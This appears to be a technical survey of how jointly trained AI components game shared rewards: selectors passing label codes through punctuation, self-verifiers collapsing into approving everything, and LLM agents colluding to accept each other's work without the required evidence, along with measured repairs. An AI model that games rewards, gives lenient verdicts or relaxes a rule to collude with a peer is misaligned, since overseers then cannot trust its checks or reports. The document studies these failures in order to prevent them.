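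The selector picked 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, and 96.3% of those came from sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance. For a rival method based on attention, which weights words by their influence on the prediction, the figure was 80.6%. However, this measure only reflects whether the words come from a sentence on the right topic, so "yellow" in a sentence about the beer's appearance counts as a success whether or not it is related to the rating.

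### A comma instead of a reason

Suppose the predictor only has to classify reviews as positive or negative, and half of them are positive. The selector could read the whole review, classify it, and pass on a full stop for positive or a comma for negative. The punctuation mark carries the full bit of information about the label, so a predictor that has learned the code is right whenever the selector is, but a person who reads the rationale learns nothing about the beer.

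Using the code even lowers the cost function. A single mark inside a review adds $\lambda_1+2\lambda_2$, while a four-word phrase adds $4\lambda_1+2\lambda_2$. If both lead to equally accurate predictions, the total is $3\lambda_1$ lower with the mark.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this failure degeneration. It is a form of collusion, and any cooperative design of this kind can fail this way if the selector is good enough to guess the label by itself. They consider star ratings less risky than two-way labels because ratings give the selector finer feedback.

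Researchers trained the original design on the parts of beer reviews that describe appearance, to see whether it degenerates. They counted every score above 0.5 as positive and penalized rationales that used more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. The selector tended to pick colour words. From a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it picked "dark-brown/black color". Most descriptions of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so the modules could use some colours to mean "positive" and others "negative".

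On reviews held out from training, this classifier was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. A repaired version of the system reached 80.4% and selected phrases such as "thick lacing", so short rationales alone do not explain the loss. A code can fail on new reviews because the predictor cannot correct the selector's wrong guesses. But the evidence for a colour code is indirect, because Yu and colleagues inferred it from the selected words and the drop in accuracy. Some colours may also be associated with lower ratings.

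### A third module that reads the leftover words

The repair adds a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. The selector loses reward when the complement predictor succeeds. This makes the design mixed, because the selector still cooperates with the original predictor but competes with the new one.

Let $L_p$ be the predictor's loss, which is low when it predicts well, and $L_c$ the complement predictor's loss. The selector pays an extra penalty proportional to

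$$\max(0,\;L_p-L_c+h)$$

where $h$ is the margin by which the leftover words must be less useful than the rationale. If the selector passes on only a comma, every informative word stays behind. Both predictors can then do well, $L_p$ and $L_c$ are nearly equal, and the selector pays about $h$. To escape the penalty, it has to take away the words that the complement predictor relies on, which puts them in the rationale.

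Yu and colleagues also tried a stronger selector, which receives a guess at the label from a separate classifier that has read the full text. This makes a code easier to learn, because the selector only has to pass the guess on. They compared both selectors with and without the opponent on a balanced set of appearance reviews, with rationales of about eight words. For the versions without an opponent, they trained a separate predictor on the leftover words just to measure what remained:

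| Selection method | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original selector with opponent | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector given the guessed label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Selector given the guessed label, with opponent | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The clearest sign of a code comes from the selector that received the guess. The predictor was almost as accurate with this selector's rationales as with the full text (87.1%). Yet the words the selector left behind were more informative than those left by a random selection. The selector had evidently taken very little of the evidence out of the text, so the predictor must have been reading something else in the rationales. Adding the opponent lowered accuracy from the leftover words by 12 points and accuracy from the rationales by less than two. The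 opponent made only a small difference for the original selector.

People could still find clues in what the repaired system left out. Two evaluators who saw only the leftover words guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5% of the time for the original design and 58.0% for the stronger selector with its opponent. Random guessing would give 50%.

Yu and colleagues prove that a rationale is optimal under their objective if it is short, is sufficient for the prediction, and leaves out little useful information. The proof assumes predictors powerful enough to extract all the information in the words they receive, and it does not guarantee that training will find such a rationale. The penalty also does not completely rule out a code. A selector could pass on the informative words along with a comma, and the predictor could keep relying on the comma. The reader would then see the right words but not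 know whether the predictor had used them.

The repair also works less well when a text contains more clues than a short rationale can hold. On the task of finding related questions from the AskUbuntu forum, the original selector with an opponent scored 48.6 out of 100 from the rationale and 46.1 from the leftover words. Yu and colleagues attribute this small gap partly to each question containing many informative words.

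### Rival selectors that argue for the wrong class

Another way to make a code useless is to let an opponent copy it. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives each class two selectors and a judge. For the positive class, an honest selector picks words from positive reviews, while a rival picks words from negative reviews that look like evidence of a positive one. The judge receives one selection at a time and has to identify which selector made it, which amounts to deciding whether the review was positive. The honest selector is rewarded more when the judge recognizes its work, and the rival is rewarded more when the judge mistakes its selection for the honest one. The negative class has a matching set of three modules.

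Suppose the honest selector always picks a full stop. Nearly every negative review contains one too, so the rival can do the same, and the judge can only guess. Now suppose that "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, and the honest selector picks it whenever it appears. The rival can pick it in at most 5% of negative reviews. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a judge who sees "excellent" can be about 86% sure (30 ÷ 35) that the selection is honest.

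Chang and colleagues derive the rival's best strategy for each word $i$:

$$q_i=\min(p_i,\;Q_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the honest selector uses the word, $Q_i$ is how often the word occurs in reviews of the opposite class, and $q_i$ is how often the rival should use it. The rival copies the honest selector until it runs out of reviews that contain the word. The honest selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class.

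This derivation treats a review as an unordered collection of words that occur independently once the class is known. It also assumes that the selectors choose each word independently and that the judge and the rival play optimally. Real reviews have word order and context. "Not excellent" contains the word "excellent", and a rival that can hide the "not" has an effective tactic that the derivation leaves out.

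In tests on beer and hotel reviews, the design agreed with human annotators better than two alternatives in five of six cases. Agreement was measured by F1 score, based on the overlap between the words the design selected and those people had marked. The design scored 59.9 for beer appearance, compared with 56.2 for Lei and colleagues' design, but 40.1 for aroma, compared with 57.3. Chang and colleagues suggest that the marked passages on aroma often mixed praise and criticism, whereas each of their selectors selects only one of the two. Because these scores measure agreement with people, they do not directly show whether the competing modules had eliminated a private code.

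### How a selector creates a false pattern in clean data

A code can develop gradually from an accident. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, explain how this can happen even in a dataset where the symbol and the label are unrelated. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all containing full stops. Early in training, the selector happens to pick a full stop from 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. Of the full stops the predictor sees, 60% now come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to lean towards "positive" when it sees one, which rewards the selector for picking full stops from positive reviews and avoiding them in negative ones. The next round of selections strengthens the pattern.

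A pattern $T$ can be uninformative in the data, so that $P(Y\mid T)=P(Y)$, but become informative once a selector $g$ chooses when to show it, so that $P(Y\mid T,g)\neq P(Y)$. Cleaning the dataset cannot prevent this because the selector creates the correlation between $T$ and $Y$.

Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to keep its selections short and coherent, so it picked about 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained very little sentiment.

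A predictor can find patterns in meaningless selections, but the experiment does not separate patterns created by the selector from ordinary overfitting. The first predictor did not do well on new reviews, so it may have memorized its training fragments. The second had never seen fragments in training, which could have lowered its score. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a predictor trained on a random 10% of the words in beer reviews reached 65.7%, so such fragments can carry some real information.

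A more direct test uses an attacker, which is another selector rewarded for picking words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick full stops from negative reviews to make the predictor label them positive. A predictor that relies on real praise is harder to fool, because the attacker will have trouble finding any in most negative reviews. The attacker had a high success rate against the original design.

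Liu and colleagues then alternate between improving the attacker and training the predictor to give each label a probability of one half when given the attacker's selections. This makes the predictor less responsive to the code, so the code is less useful to the selector.

This could backfire when a negative review contains real praise, because the predictor would learn to treat that praise as neutral. Suppose a phrase of praise occurs in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews and $P_2$ of negative ones. If the selector picks it from the positive reviews and the attacker picks it from the negative ones, the predictor settles on a probability of

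$$1-\frac{P_2}{2(P_1+P_2)}$$

that a review with the phrase is positive. For praise found in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, this is 90%, so the predictor can still use it. As long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews, the figure never falls below 75%.

In theory, the attacker makes a code less useful than good evidence but not worthless. A full stop occurs in all reviews of both classes, so in the same formula $P_1=P_2=1$ and the predictor would settle on 75%. It would still infer the right label from the code, but with less confidence than from real praise. In practice, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50% after this training, no better than chance, which suggests that the predictor had stopped relying on such patterns.

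The rationales also came closer to those of human annotators. In nine tests on beer reviews, the F1 score rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points. The largest gain was on hotel service, where the F1 score rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while prediction accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. A designer who watched only the shared reward would have missed both the original problem and the improvement.

### Repairs that need no opponent

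Two other repairs disrupt the code without giving any module a reason to make another fail. In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) train the predictor on rationales in which some of the less important words have been replaced with random ones. They count a word as less important if it occurs in many texts, so commas and words like "the" are likely to be replaced. This often garbles a code that depends on them but usually leaves a phrase like "cast perfectly" intact.

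They tested this on movie reviews, because BeerAdvocate had asked for the beer reviews to be withdrawn. The selector was BERT, a pretrained language model. Without noise, updating BERT's weights during training produced worse rationales (an F1 score of 27.6) than keeping them fixed (30.0). With noise, the scores rose to 33.3 with updated weights and 30.5 with fixed weights. A more capable selector can find better evidence, but it is also better at exploiting quirks of the predictor, and Storek and colleagues argue that the shared objective does not reward finding evidence over exploiting those quirks.

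With noise, the rationales improved on FEVER, a dataset for checking factual claims, but prediction accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.2%. The selector also learned to skip common words such as "film" even when they belonged in the rationale. Because the method targets common words, it should work less well against a code made of rarer words, such as the names of colours.

The other repair has the selector and the predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into numerical representations. In *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the encoder processes the full text for the selector and the rationale for the predictor. Because the encoder must represent whole reviews well, it is less able to specialize in commas. This is an intuition about training, not a proof that training no longer rewards private codes. In DAC, by contrast, separate weights for the searcher and the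 generator worked slightly better than shared ones.

Liu and colleagues compared these repairs with their attacker on the same data. These are the F1 scores for rationales of about 10% of the text:

| Task | Original design | Noise | Shared encoder | Attacker | Shared encoder and attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 59.8 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
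| Beer palate | 58.7 | 46.2 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 51.7 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 |

The attacker averaged 53.6 and the shared encoder 52.6, compared with 47.2 for the original design. Noise averaged 48.8 and lowered scores on two of the six tasks. When rationales could include 20% of the text, the shared encoder beat the attacker by 4 points on appearance and 15 on aroma. The shared encoder therefore provided most of the attacker's benefit without an opponent, although adding the attacker to it helped in every test.

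The differences between the repairs are uncertain. Each text result comes from a single training run, and several of the researchers who developed the attacker also developed the shared encoder. The comparison omits both the complement predictor and the rival selectors.

### From small classifiers to language models

Most of these experiments used small networks that learned a single task with two possible labels. A comma has no fixed meaning for such a predictor before training, so training can give it any meaning. A code is harder to establish in a question-answering pipeline, because the sending module must already have the answer, the receiving module must be able to learn the code, and the message must have room for the answer. MMOA-RAG's selector, for example, can keep any subset of its ten passages. If their order doesn't matter, its choice can carry at most ten bits, which is more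 than enough for a yes-or-no question but can distinguish only about a thousand answers.

However, greater capability does not remove the incentive. The results with BERT and with the selector that received a guess at the label suggest that a stronger selector can make things worse. Liu and colleagues also report low scores for the original design with BERT. Its F1 score on beer appearance was 20.0 with BERT and 48.8 with the small network, though the settings were not identical. Adding a shared encoder and an attacker raised the BERT score to 33.6.

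The paper's one experiment with a larger language model did not test whether two larger modules would agree on a private code, because a single model produced both the label and the rationale. The experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the labels and prompted it for both outputs. Its rationales scored 60.2 on beer appearance, 59.8 on aroma and 50.4 on palate, while those of the small classifier trained with an attacker scored 57.8, 66.6 and 62.0.

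Keeping the generator's weights fixed would stop it from learning a new code, but a trained selector could still exploit the generator's existing quirks. Using an opponent is harder when the answers are open-ended, because rival selectors need a list of classes to select evidence for, and the complement predictor needs a label to predict. For the customer with the laptop, the opponent would first need a plausible wrong answer, such as "30 days", and then evidence that seems to support it. A later design trains language models this way, using misleading passages.

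## One model trained as both generator and verifier

In the text classifier, the selector and the predictor had to develop a private code before they could earn rewards without explaining anything. A generator and a verifier that share weights can more easily earn rewards without doing better work, because training can make the verifier more lenient. Designers still have good reasons to train one model for both jobs, and several groups have published the failures they encountered and their fixes.

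### Why designers combine the two jobs

A verifier trained in advance learns from the answers the generator was writing at the time. As the generator improves, its mistakes change, so the verifier ends up judging answers unlike those it learned from. If both jobs are part of the same training run, the verifier is always trained on current answers.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that writes computer programs and also judges them. One version learned to judge from programs it had just written, and another from programs the model had written before training began. When each version then chose among its own solutions to new problems, the first did better on every benchmark. *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result from freezing the generator and training only the verifier. The verifier improved for a while and then levelled off, because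 the generator's answers no longer gave it anything new to learn from.

The other reason to train one model for both roles is to save computing resources. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft-SVeRL* that a model judging its own answers needs no second model running alongside it during training. It can also learn when no stronger judge is available.

All of these projects mainly use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every output in a group gets the same score, the group provides no training signal.

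### A verifier that learned to say yes

Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Before training, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The verifier answers each question, and the generator's reward depends on the share of items that the verifier approves, so a response that meets only some of the requirements can earn partial credit.

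Suppose the generator satisfies a share $c$ of the items, and the verifier approves satisfied items with probability $a$ and failed items with probability $b$. If the reward is simply the share of approved items, its average is

$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,b$$

Suppose the generator satisfies 70% of the items ($c$ = 0.7), and the verifier approves 90% of those ($a$ = 0.9) and 30% of the failed ones ($b$ = 0.3). The average reward is then 0.72. It rises to 0.78 if the generator satisfies 80% of the items, or if the verifier instead starts approving half of the failed ones. When the verifier is a separate, fixed model, the generator can raise the reward only by writing better responses or finding bad ones that the verifier happens to approve. If the two jobs share weights, training can also raise $b$ directly.

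Dash and colleagues call the result always-yes collapse. They measured it with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. In a naive version with shared weights and no safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, while the reward the model gave itself improved. Their runs also left out MMOA-RAG's penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and this may have made the fall steeper.

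Shared weights cause a second problem even if the verifier doesn't become more lenient. If a model fails to follow an instruction and doesn't detect the error while writing a response, it will probably miss the error again when checking the response. The verifier may be most overconfident about the answers the generator is most likely to produce.

One experiment helps to separate the effects of the verifier's growing leniency from those of its poor judgement. Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier, so training could not make it more lenient. After 200 steps, the generator scored 73.83, almost exactly where it had started. With GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model, as the verifier, the generator reached 82.41 in the same number of steps. This suggests that growing leniency caused the fall in the naive version, while poor judgement prevented any gain with the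 frozen copy. Some of that poor judgement may have come from the model's general weakness as a verifier, not from errors it shared with the generator.

The first part of the repair is to have the model judge each item several times and pass it only if at least 75% of the votes are yes. If each vote on a failed item has a 50% chance of being yes, the chance of at least six yes votes out of eight is only 14%. Repetition reduces random errors, but it does little about a lenient verifier. If each vote has a 95% chance of being yes, the failed item still passes 99% of the time.

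Dash and colleagues therefore also train the model on a fixed set of responses with known labels, rewarding it for giving the right verdict. These labels provide an external check on the verifier's judgement. The researchers add examples from the current generator, using the repeated votes as labels. With eight votes, six or more yes votes give the label "yes", three or fewer give "no", and the program skips items with four or five. These examples are less reliable than the fixed set, but they include the generator's latest mistakes.

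The last part is a penalty on yes votes. If a response fails at least one item on its checklist, the penalty makes the verifier less likely to vote yes on any item for that response. This counteracts the drift towards leniency, but it also discourages correct yes votes. For example, a response with three bullet points about Paris that uses the word "travel" deserves two yes votes even if it fails another item, and the penalty makes both less likely.

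The results show that the strength of this penalty matters:

| Version | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.89 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.77 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, weaker penalty | 75.56 |
| With examples from the current generator added | 76.27 |
| With eight votes instead of three | 77.02 |

All of these versions trained for only 100 steps, so the results don't show whether the repair would hold for the 400 steps over which the naive version collapsed. The repaired model also relied on labelled examples and on checklists from a stronger model.

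### A verifier that rejected everything

The opposite failure appeared in work on mathematics without answer keys. Pan, Yan and colleagues started from TTRL, a method that generates many solutions to a problem and rewards those that match the most common final answer. Most of the rewards can be right even when that answer is wrong. Suppose that out of 64 solutions, 8 agree on a wrong answer, 4 give the right one, and the other 52 give various other wrong answers. The wrong answer wins the vote, but those 52 solutions still correctly earn 0, so 81% of the rewards are right.

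Training rewards agreement even when the answer is wrong. If 60 of the 64 solutions come to agree on a wrong answer, at most 4 rewards are right. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. On one small model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80% during training.

CoVerRL adds a verifier that shares the generator's weights. The verifier checks up to eight of the solutions that gave the most common answer, and training uses the problem only if it accepts more than half of those it checks. The verifier also learns from the votes, counting solutions with the most common answer as correct and a solution with the least common answer as wrong. If the verifier rejects a solution, the model tries to revise it.

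Pan and colleagues first tried a simpler combination. They applied PAG, an existing method for training a model to check and revise its work, to TTRL's majority labels. The verifier came to reject almost everything. The share of correct answers it accepted fell almost to zero, while the share of wrong answers it rejected rose to nearly 100%, so the second figure alone would have made the verifier look excellent. Accuracy after revision fell from about 0.45 to nearly zero because the model discarded its correct answers along with the wrong ones. Accuracy on the first attempt then collapsed as well.

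Pan and colleagues trace this to an imbalance in how varied the training examples are. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to use similar reasoning, while wrong solutions contain many different errors. The verifier therefore overfits to the features of wrong solutions and stops recognising correct ones.

RL Tango's verifier failed the same way for a simpler reason. Early in training, its generator got most problems wrong, so most of the verifier's examples were labeled "incorrect". If the generator is right 10% of the time, a verifier that rejects everything gets an average reward of 0.9. The verifier in RL Tango is a separate model that shares no weights with the generator, so unbalanced labels alone are enough to cause blanket rejection.

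CoVerRL uses equal numbers of positive and negative checks for each problem. A verifier that rejects everything then earns 0.5, the same as one that accepts everything, while perfect judgement earns 1. GRPO also adjusts how strongly it trains each kind of verdict. If the verifier accepts a certain kind of solution with probability $p$, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

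The training signal is largest when the verifier is as likely to accept an answer as to reject it. A verifier that accepts 90% of majority answers and half of rare ones gets a signal of 0.3 on the majority answers and 0.5 on the rare ones, so training concentrates on the harder verdicts. The formula also implies that balance is better at preventing a skewed verifier than at correcting one. If the verifier already accepts only 1% of correct answers, the signal on them is 0.1, and if it accepts none, there is no signal.

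CoVerRL did not collapse, but it also replaced PAG's training algorithm with GRPO, so the comparison doesn't show how much balance alone contributed. Zha and colleagues used a milder correction for their verifier, weighting each class of example by the inverse square root of its size. If 90% of the examples are wrong solutions, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one, and the total weight of the wrong examples falls from nine times that of the correct ones to three times.

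The balanced verifier still shared some of the generator's errors. In one model, the share of wrong solutions the verifier filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50% during training, while it discarded only about 5% of correct ones. A wrong majority answer that passes the filter goes back into training labeled "correct", so the model learns the same mistake as both generator and verifier. Even so, the share of problems with a correct majority label rose from 75% to 88%. With a frozen verifier, first-attempt accuracy was about the same as with TTRL alone. Dash and colleagues' experiment with a frozen copy had a similar result.

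### Safe scores and empty answers

Singh and colleagues had a much stronger external check, because they could run the model's programs on test cases. Their verifier reads two programs at a time and scores each from 1 to 10. They use pairs because models that judge programs one at a time often give nearly all of them high scores. In one example, a model gave 12 of 16 programs the top score before this training, although only 4 were correct.

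To train the verifier, they convert each score to a number $v$ between 0 and 1 and compare it with $y$, which is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 if it fails. With the natural reward, $1-|v-y|$, the verifier tended to settle on $v=0.5$ for every program, which guarantees a reward of 0.5 and avoids large errors.

The middle score is not actually the best choice for a verifier that can tell good programs from bad ones. If a program is correct with probability $q$, the expected reward is

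$$(1-q)+(2q-1)\,v$$

When $q$ = 0.6, a score of 0.5 earns 0.5 and a score of 1 earns 0.6 on average. Giving a score of 1 instead of 0.5 therefore gains the verifier only 0.1, and it gains nothing when $q$ = 0.5. A verifier that is still inaccurate has little incentive to move its scores away from 0.5.

Singh and colleagues solved this by giving no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the truth. The middle score then earns 0, while a score of 1 still earns 0.6 on average, so the incentive to commit is six times as large as before. In a version of the system that judged one program at a time, leaving out this threshold made the model worse at writing programs as well as at verifying them. The drawback of the threshold is that the verifier no longer has any incentive to express doubt, since a score of 1 earns the most on average even when it is only 60% confident.

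Another weakness is that the model can earn more reward by submitting empty programs than by seriously attempting hard problems. A verifier can easily recognise an empty program as wrong and earn almost the full reward for saying so. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, and its verdicts on serious attempts earn 0.6 on average. If both jobs count equally, serious attempts earn an average total of 0.65, while empty programs earn nearly 1, all of it from verification.

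The generator's reward offers little protection against a collapse into empty answers, because an empty program and a nearly correct one both earn 0. If all the attempts at a problem fail, they score the same, which gives GRPO no learning signal. However, the formula doesn't directly credit the generator for making the verifier's job easier, so any pressure towards empty answers has to come indirectly, through the weights that the two jobs share. Singh and colleagues say this collapse may happen if the verifier trains on pairs of wrong programs.

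If the verifier is trained only on pairs with at least one correct program, it receives no reward when the generator writes only empty programs, because no such pairs exist. But at least half of the programs in its training are then correct, which favours approval. The verifier is also never trained on pairs of two wrong programs, although it will often face them on hard problems.

Answers can shrink to almost nothing even when the verifier is a separate, fixed model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes one case in which a small model's average answer to health questions fell from 808 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about one in 40 training steps, and its score dropped below where it had started. The verifier's output can shrink as well. When Pan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in one of their models, its responses went from over 500 tokens to almost none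 within 100 steps. It gave verdicts without examining the solutions, and its verification accuracy suffered. Designers should therefore track output length whether or not the modules share weights.

### A separate verifier trained alongside the generator

RL Tango also trains the verifier on the generator's current answers, but the two models do not share weights. The generator is a model specialised in mathematics, and the verifier is a general model of similar size that is initially worse at mathematics. The training program updates the generator three times for every update of the verifier.

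The verifier marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect and then gives a final verdict. It earns a reward if the verdict matches the answer key, plus a smaller one for following the required format. The generator earns 1 for a correct final answer. It also gains or loses $1/K$ for each of its $K$ steps, depending on the verifier's marks, so it can't earn more just by adding steps.

The step marks address the credit assignment problem. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, a reward for the final answer alone penalises all ten steps, while accurate marks penalise only the faulty ones. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) notes that writing such marks by hand is slow. Zha and colleagues' verifier learned to mark steps even though training rewarded accuracy only in its final verdict. On ProcessBench, which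 tests whether a model can find errors in mathematical reasoning, it averaged 43.9. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size without this training, averaged 32.6, and a mathematics model ten times as large averaged 45.5.

This design removes the easiest way for over-approval to develop, because updates to the generator don't change the verifier, and the verifier's reward rises only when it agrees with the answer key. The step marks also have little influence on the generator. In the main version, their weight in its training signal starts at 10% and later falls to 0.1%. Neither module benefits from the other's mistakes, so the design is cooperative, unlike one that rewards a critic for finding the generator's errors.

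### How much joint training added

Each group compared its system with one that trained only the generator:

| System | Weights | What the verifier learned from | Gain over training the generator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-SVeRL | Shared | Labelled examples and its own repeated votes | 3.2 points on IFEval |
| CoVerRL | Shared | Majority votes | 2.7 to 3.8 points on first attempts, 4.7 to 5.9 after revision |
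| V1 | Shared | Test cases | 2.7, 2.9 and 8.7 points on three programming benchmarks |
| RL Tango | Separate | Answer key | 9.1 points on average across five mathematics benchmarks |

V1 makes the fairest comparison. Both versions produced eight outputs per problem in training, but the joint version used four of them for verification, so its generator learned from half as many programs and still improved more. CoVerRL, by contrast, used 6% to 20% more training samples than TTRL.

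RL Tango's larger gain is harder to interpret. The two versions had the same number of generator updates, but the joint version used extra computing power to run and train a second model. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the improvement from 10% to 20% on one of them means three more correct answers. The gains of about seven points on two larger benchmarks are more reliable.

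The Soft-SVeRL figure is measured against the frozen copy, and that run lasted 200 steps instead of 100. The generator did much better with separate, stronger verifiers than with the shared one. After 500 steps, it reached 84.2 with a fixed verifier of 20 billion parameters and 85.0 with one of 120 billion, compared with 77.0 for the self-verifying model after 100 steps. Training directly on the rule-based checks gave 88.9.

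But a separate verifier is not always better. In a simple task of joining the last letters of words, Zha and colleagues froze a weak verifier and trained only the generator. The verifier's inaccurate marks held the generator back for the first 20 steps, and the generator ended up less accurate than one trained with no verifier.

None of these experiments compares training the same generator and verifier with shared weights and with separate ones. The closest comparison is from DAC, where using separate weights for searching and answering gave a gain of just over one point. Neither module judged the other, so the difference could be larger when a lenient verdict raises the reward.

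## Agents that check each other's work over many rounds

A verifier can become lenient without any change to its weights if it remembers how its earlier verdicts turned out. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) showed this with a game for two agents, language models that can use tools such as a code runner. Each agent does its own task and then checks the other's work, so both act as generator and verifier. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain why the agents stop insisting on evidence, and they train a model to keep insisting on it.

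### A log too long to send

Each run of the game lasts ten episodes. In every episode the agents, Alice and Bob, receive separate tasks, such as deciding whether a short program has a bug or finding an answer in a database. A log records every tool call an agent makes. The agents then exchange messages for five rounds, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

The rule allows an agent to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log. Logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but a message can hold only 200, so an agent can send about 1,000 characters in five rounds. The other agent therefore never receives the complete log and must reject to follow the rule.

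A verdict scores 10 points if it correctly says whether the work was right. Both agents receive the total for the two verdicts, so neither gains from the other's mistakes. Each agent then learns its score and whether its verdict was right, and writes a private note about the reasons. It remembers all of this in later episodes. Its instructions are to earn as many points as possible while following the rule, and to use completed episodes to improve.

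In the original study, Luo and colleagues report that across ten models, both agents came to accept the other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs. This never happened in the first episode. In one run, an agent noted after the second episode that it had been marked wrong for rejecting correct work and should read the rule as asking for "sufficient evidence", and it accepted the work in the third episode. Of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without a log.

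This collusion involves no plan to deceive anyone. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), an auditor asked colluding agents whether the complete log had arrived. None of their 60 answers was false, although they had accepted the other agent's work in 50 of the 60 verdicts.

The damage is easy to overlook because most of the accepted work is correct. It shows up in the test that Luo and colleagues ran with Qwen3.6-27B before training it. Their reported rates imply that the agents accepted 124 of 174 correct answers (71%) and 21 of 26 incorrect ones (81%). Acceptance was therefore no evidence that an answer was correct.

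### Why blind acceptance pays

Suppose Bob's work is correct with probability $p$, and Alice has no evidence about it. She earns an average of $10p$ points if she accepts the work and $10(1-p)$ if she rejects it, so accepting earns more whenever Bob is right more than half the time. In this game the agents solve about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earns about 8.7 points on average, while rejecting, as the rule requires, earns about 1.3.

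The electronics shop's verifier was rewarded for agreeing with an answer key, so it did best by judging perfectly. Alice gets the same kind of reward, but it fails here because she can't tell good work from bad, so she agrees with the key most often by guessing the more common answer.

A designer might try to fix this by adding a penalty for accepting incorrect work. Let a right verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1, and let a wrong acceptance cost an extra $\lambda$. The average rewards are then

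$$E_{\text{accept}}=p-(1-p)(1+\lambda),\qquad E_{\text{reject}}=(1-p)-p$$

The two are equal when $\lambda(1-p)=4p-2$, so rejecting pays better only if the penalty exceeds

$$\lambda^*=\frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

As Bob becomes more reliable, the numerator approaches 2 and the denominator approaches zero, so the necessary penalty grows without limit:

| How often the peer is right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
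| 60% | 1 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

A penalty of 12, set for today's agents, will no longer deter blind acceptance once they reach 95% accuracy. A very large penalty makes training erratic because rare mistakes dominate the rewards.

The incentive doesn't fully determine whether a model colludes. Gemma 4 31B solved 86% of its tasks and colluded in 14% of episodes, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 83.5% and colluded in 85%. The two faced nearly the same incentive, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

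Designers of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and similar systems, face a related problem called the verifier's dilemma. According to *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024), if a system deters all cheating, its verifiers never find any, so when checking has a cost, they do better to report success without looking. As cheating becomes rarer, the expected payout from any fixed reward for catching it eventually falls below the cost of checking.

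One established fix is to plant deliberate errors and reward verifiers for finding them. If checking an item takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of reward and 5% of items contain a planted error, any reward above 20 units per find makes checking worthwhile. However, this only helps a verifier that could find the errors by trying, which Alice could not do without access to Bob's log.

Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other would be worse. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade each other's essays. If their reward depends on agreement, they can all grade by something obvious, such as length, and agree without reading. The remedy is to compare some grades with a teaching assistant's and give a constant reward for the rest. If the comparisons are frequent enough, each student has a reason to read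 carefully, regardless of what the others do. An external check can therefore work without covering every verdict.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

If the reward causes the collusion, removing the reward might be expected to end it. Cahyono tested this with three models in a version of the game that had only code tasks and two rounds of messages. For each model, he saved the memories of 15 pairs of agents just after their second joint acceptance, then restarted the same pairs under different conditions. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

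| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Notice that rewards have stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
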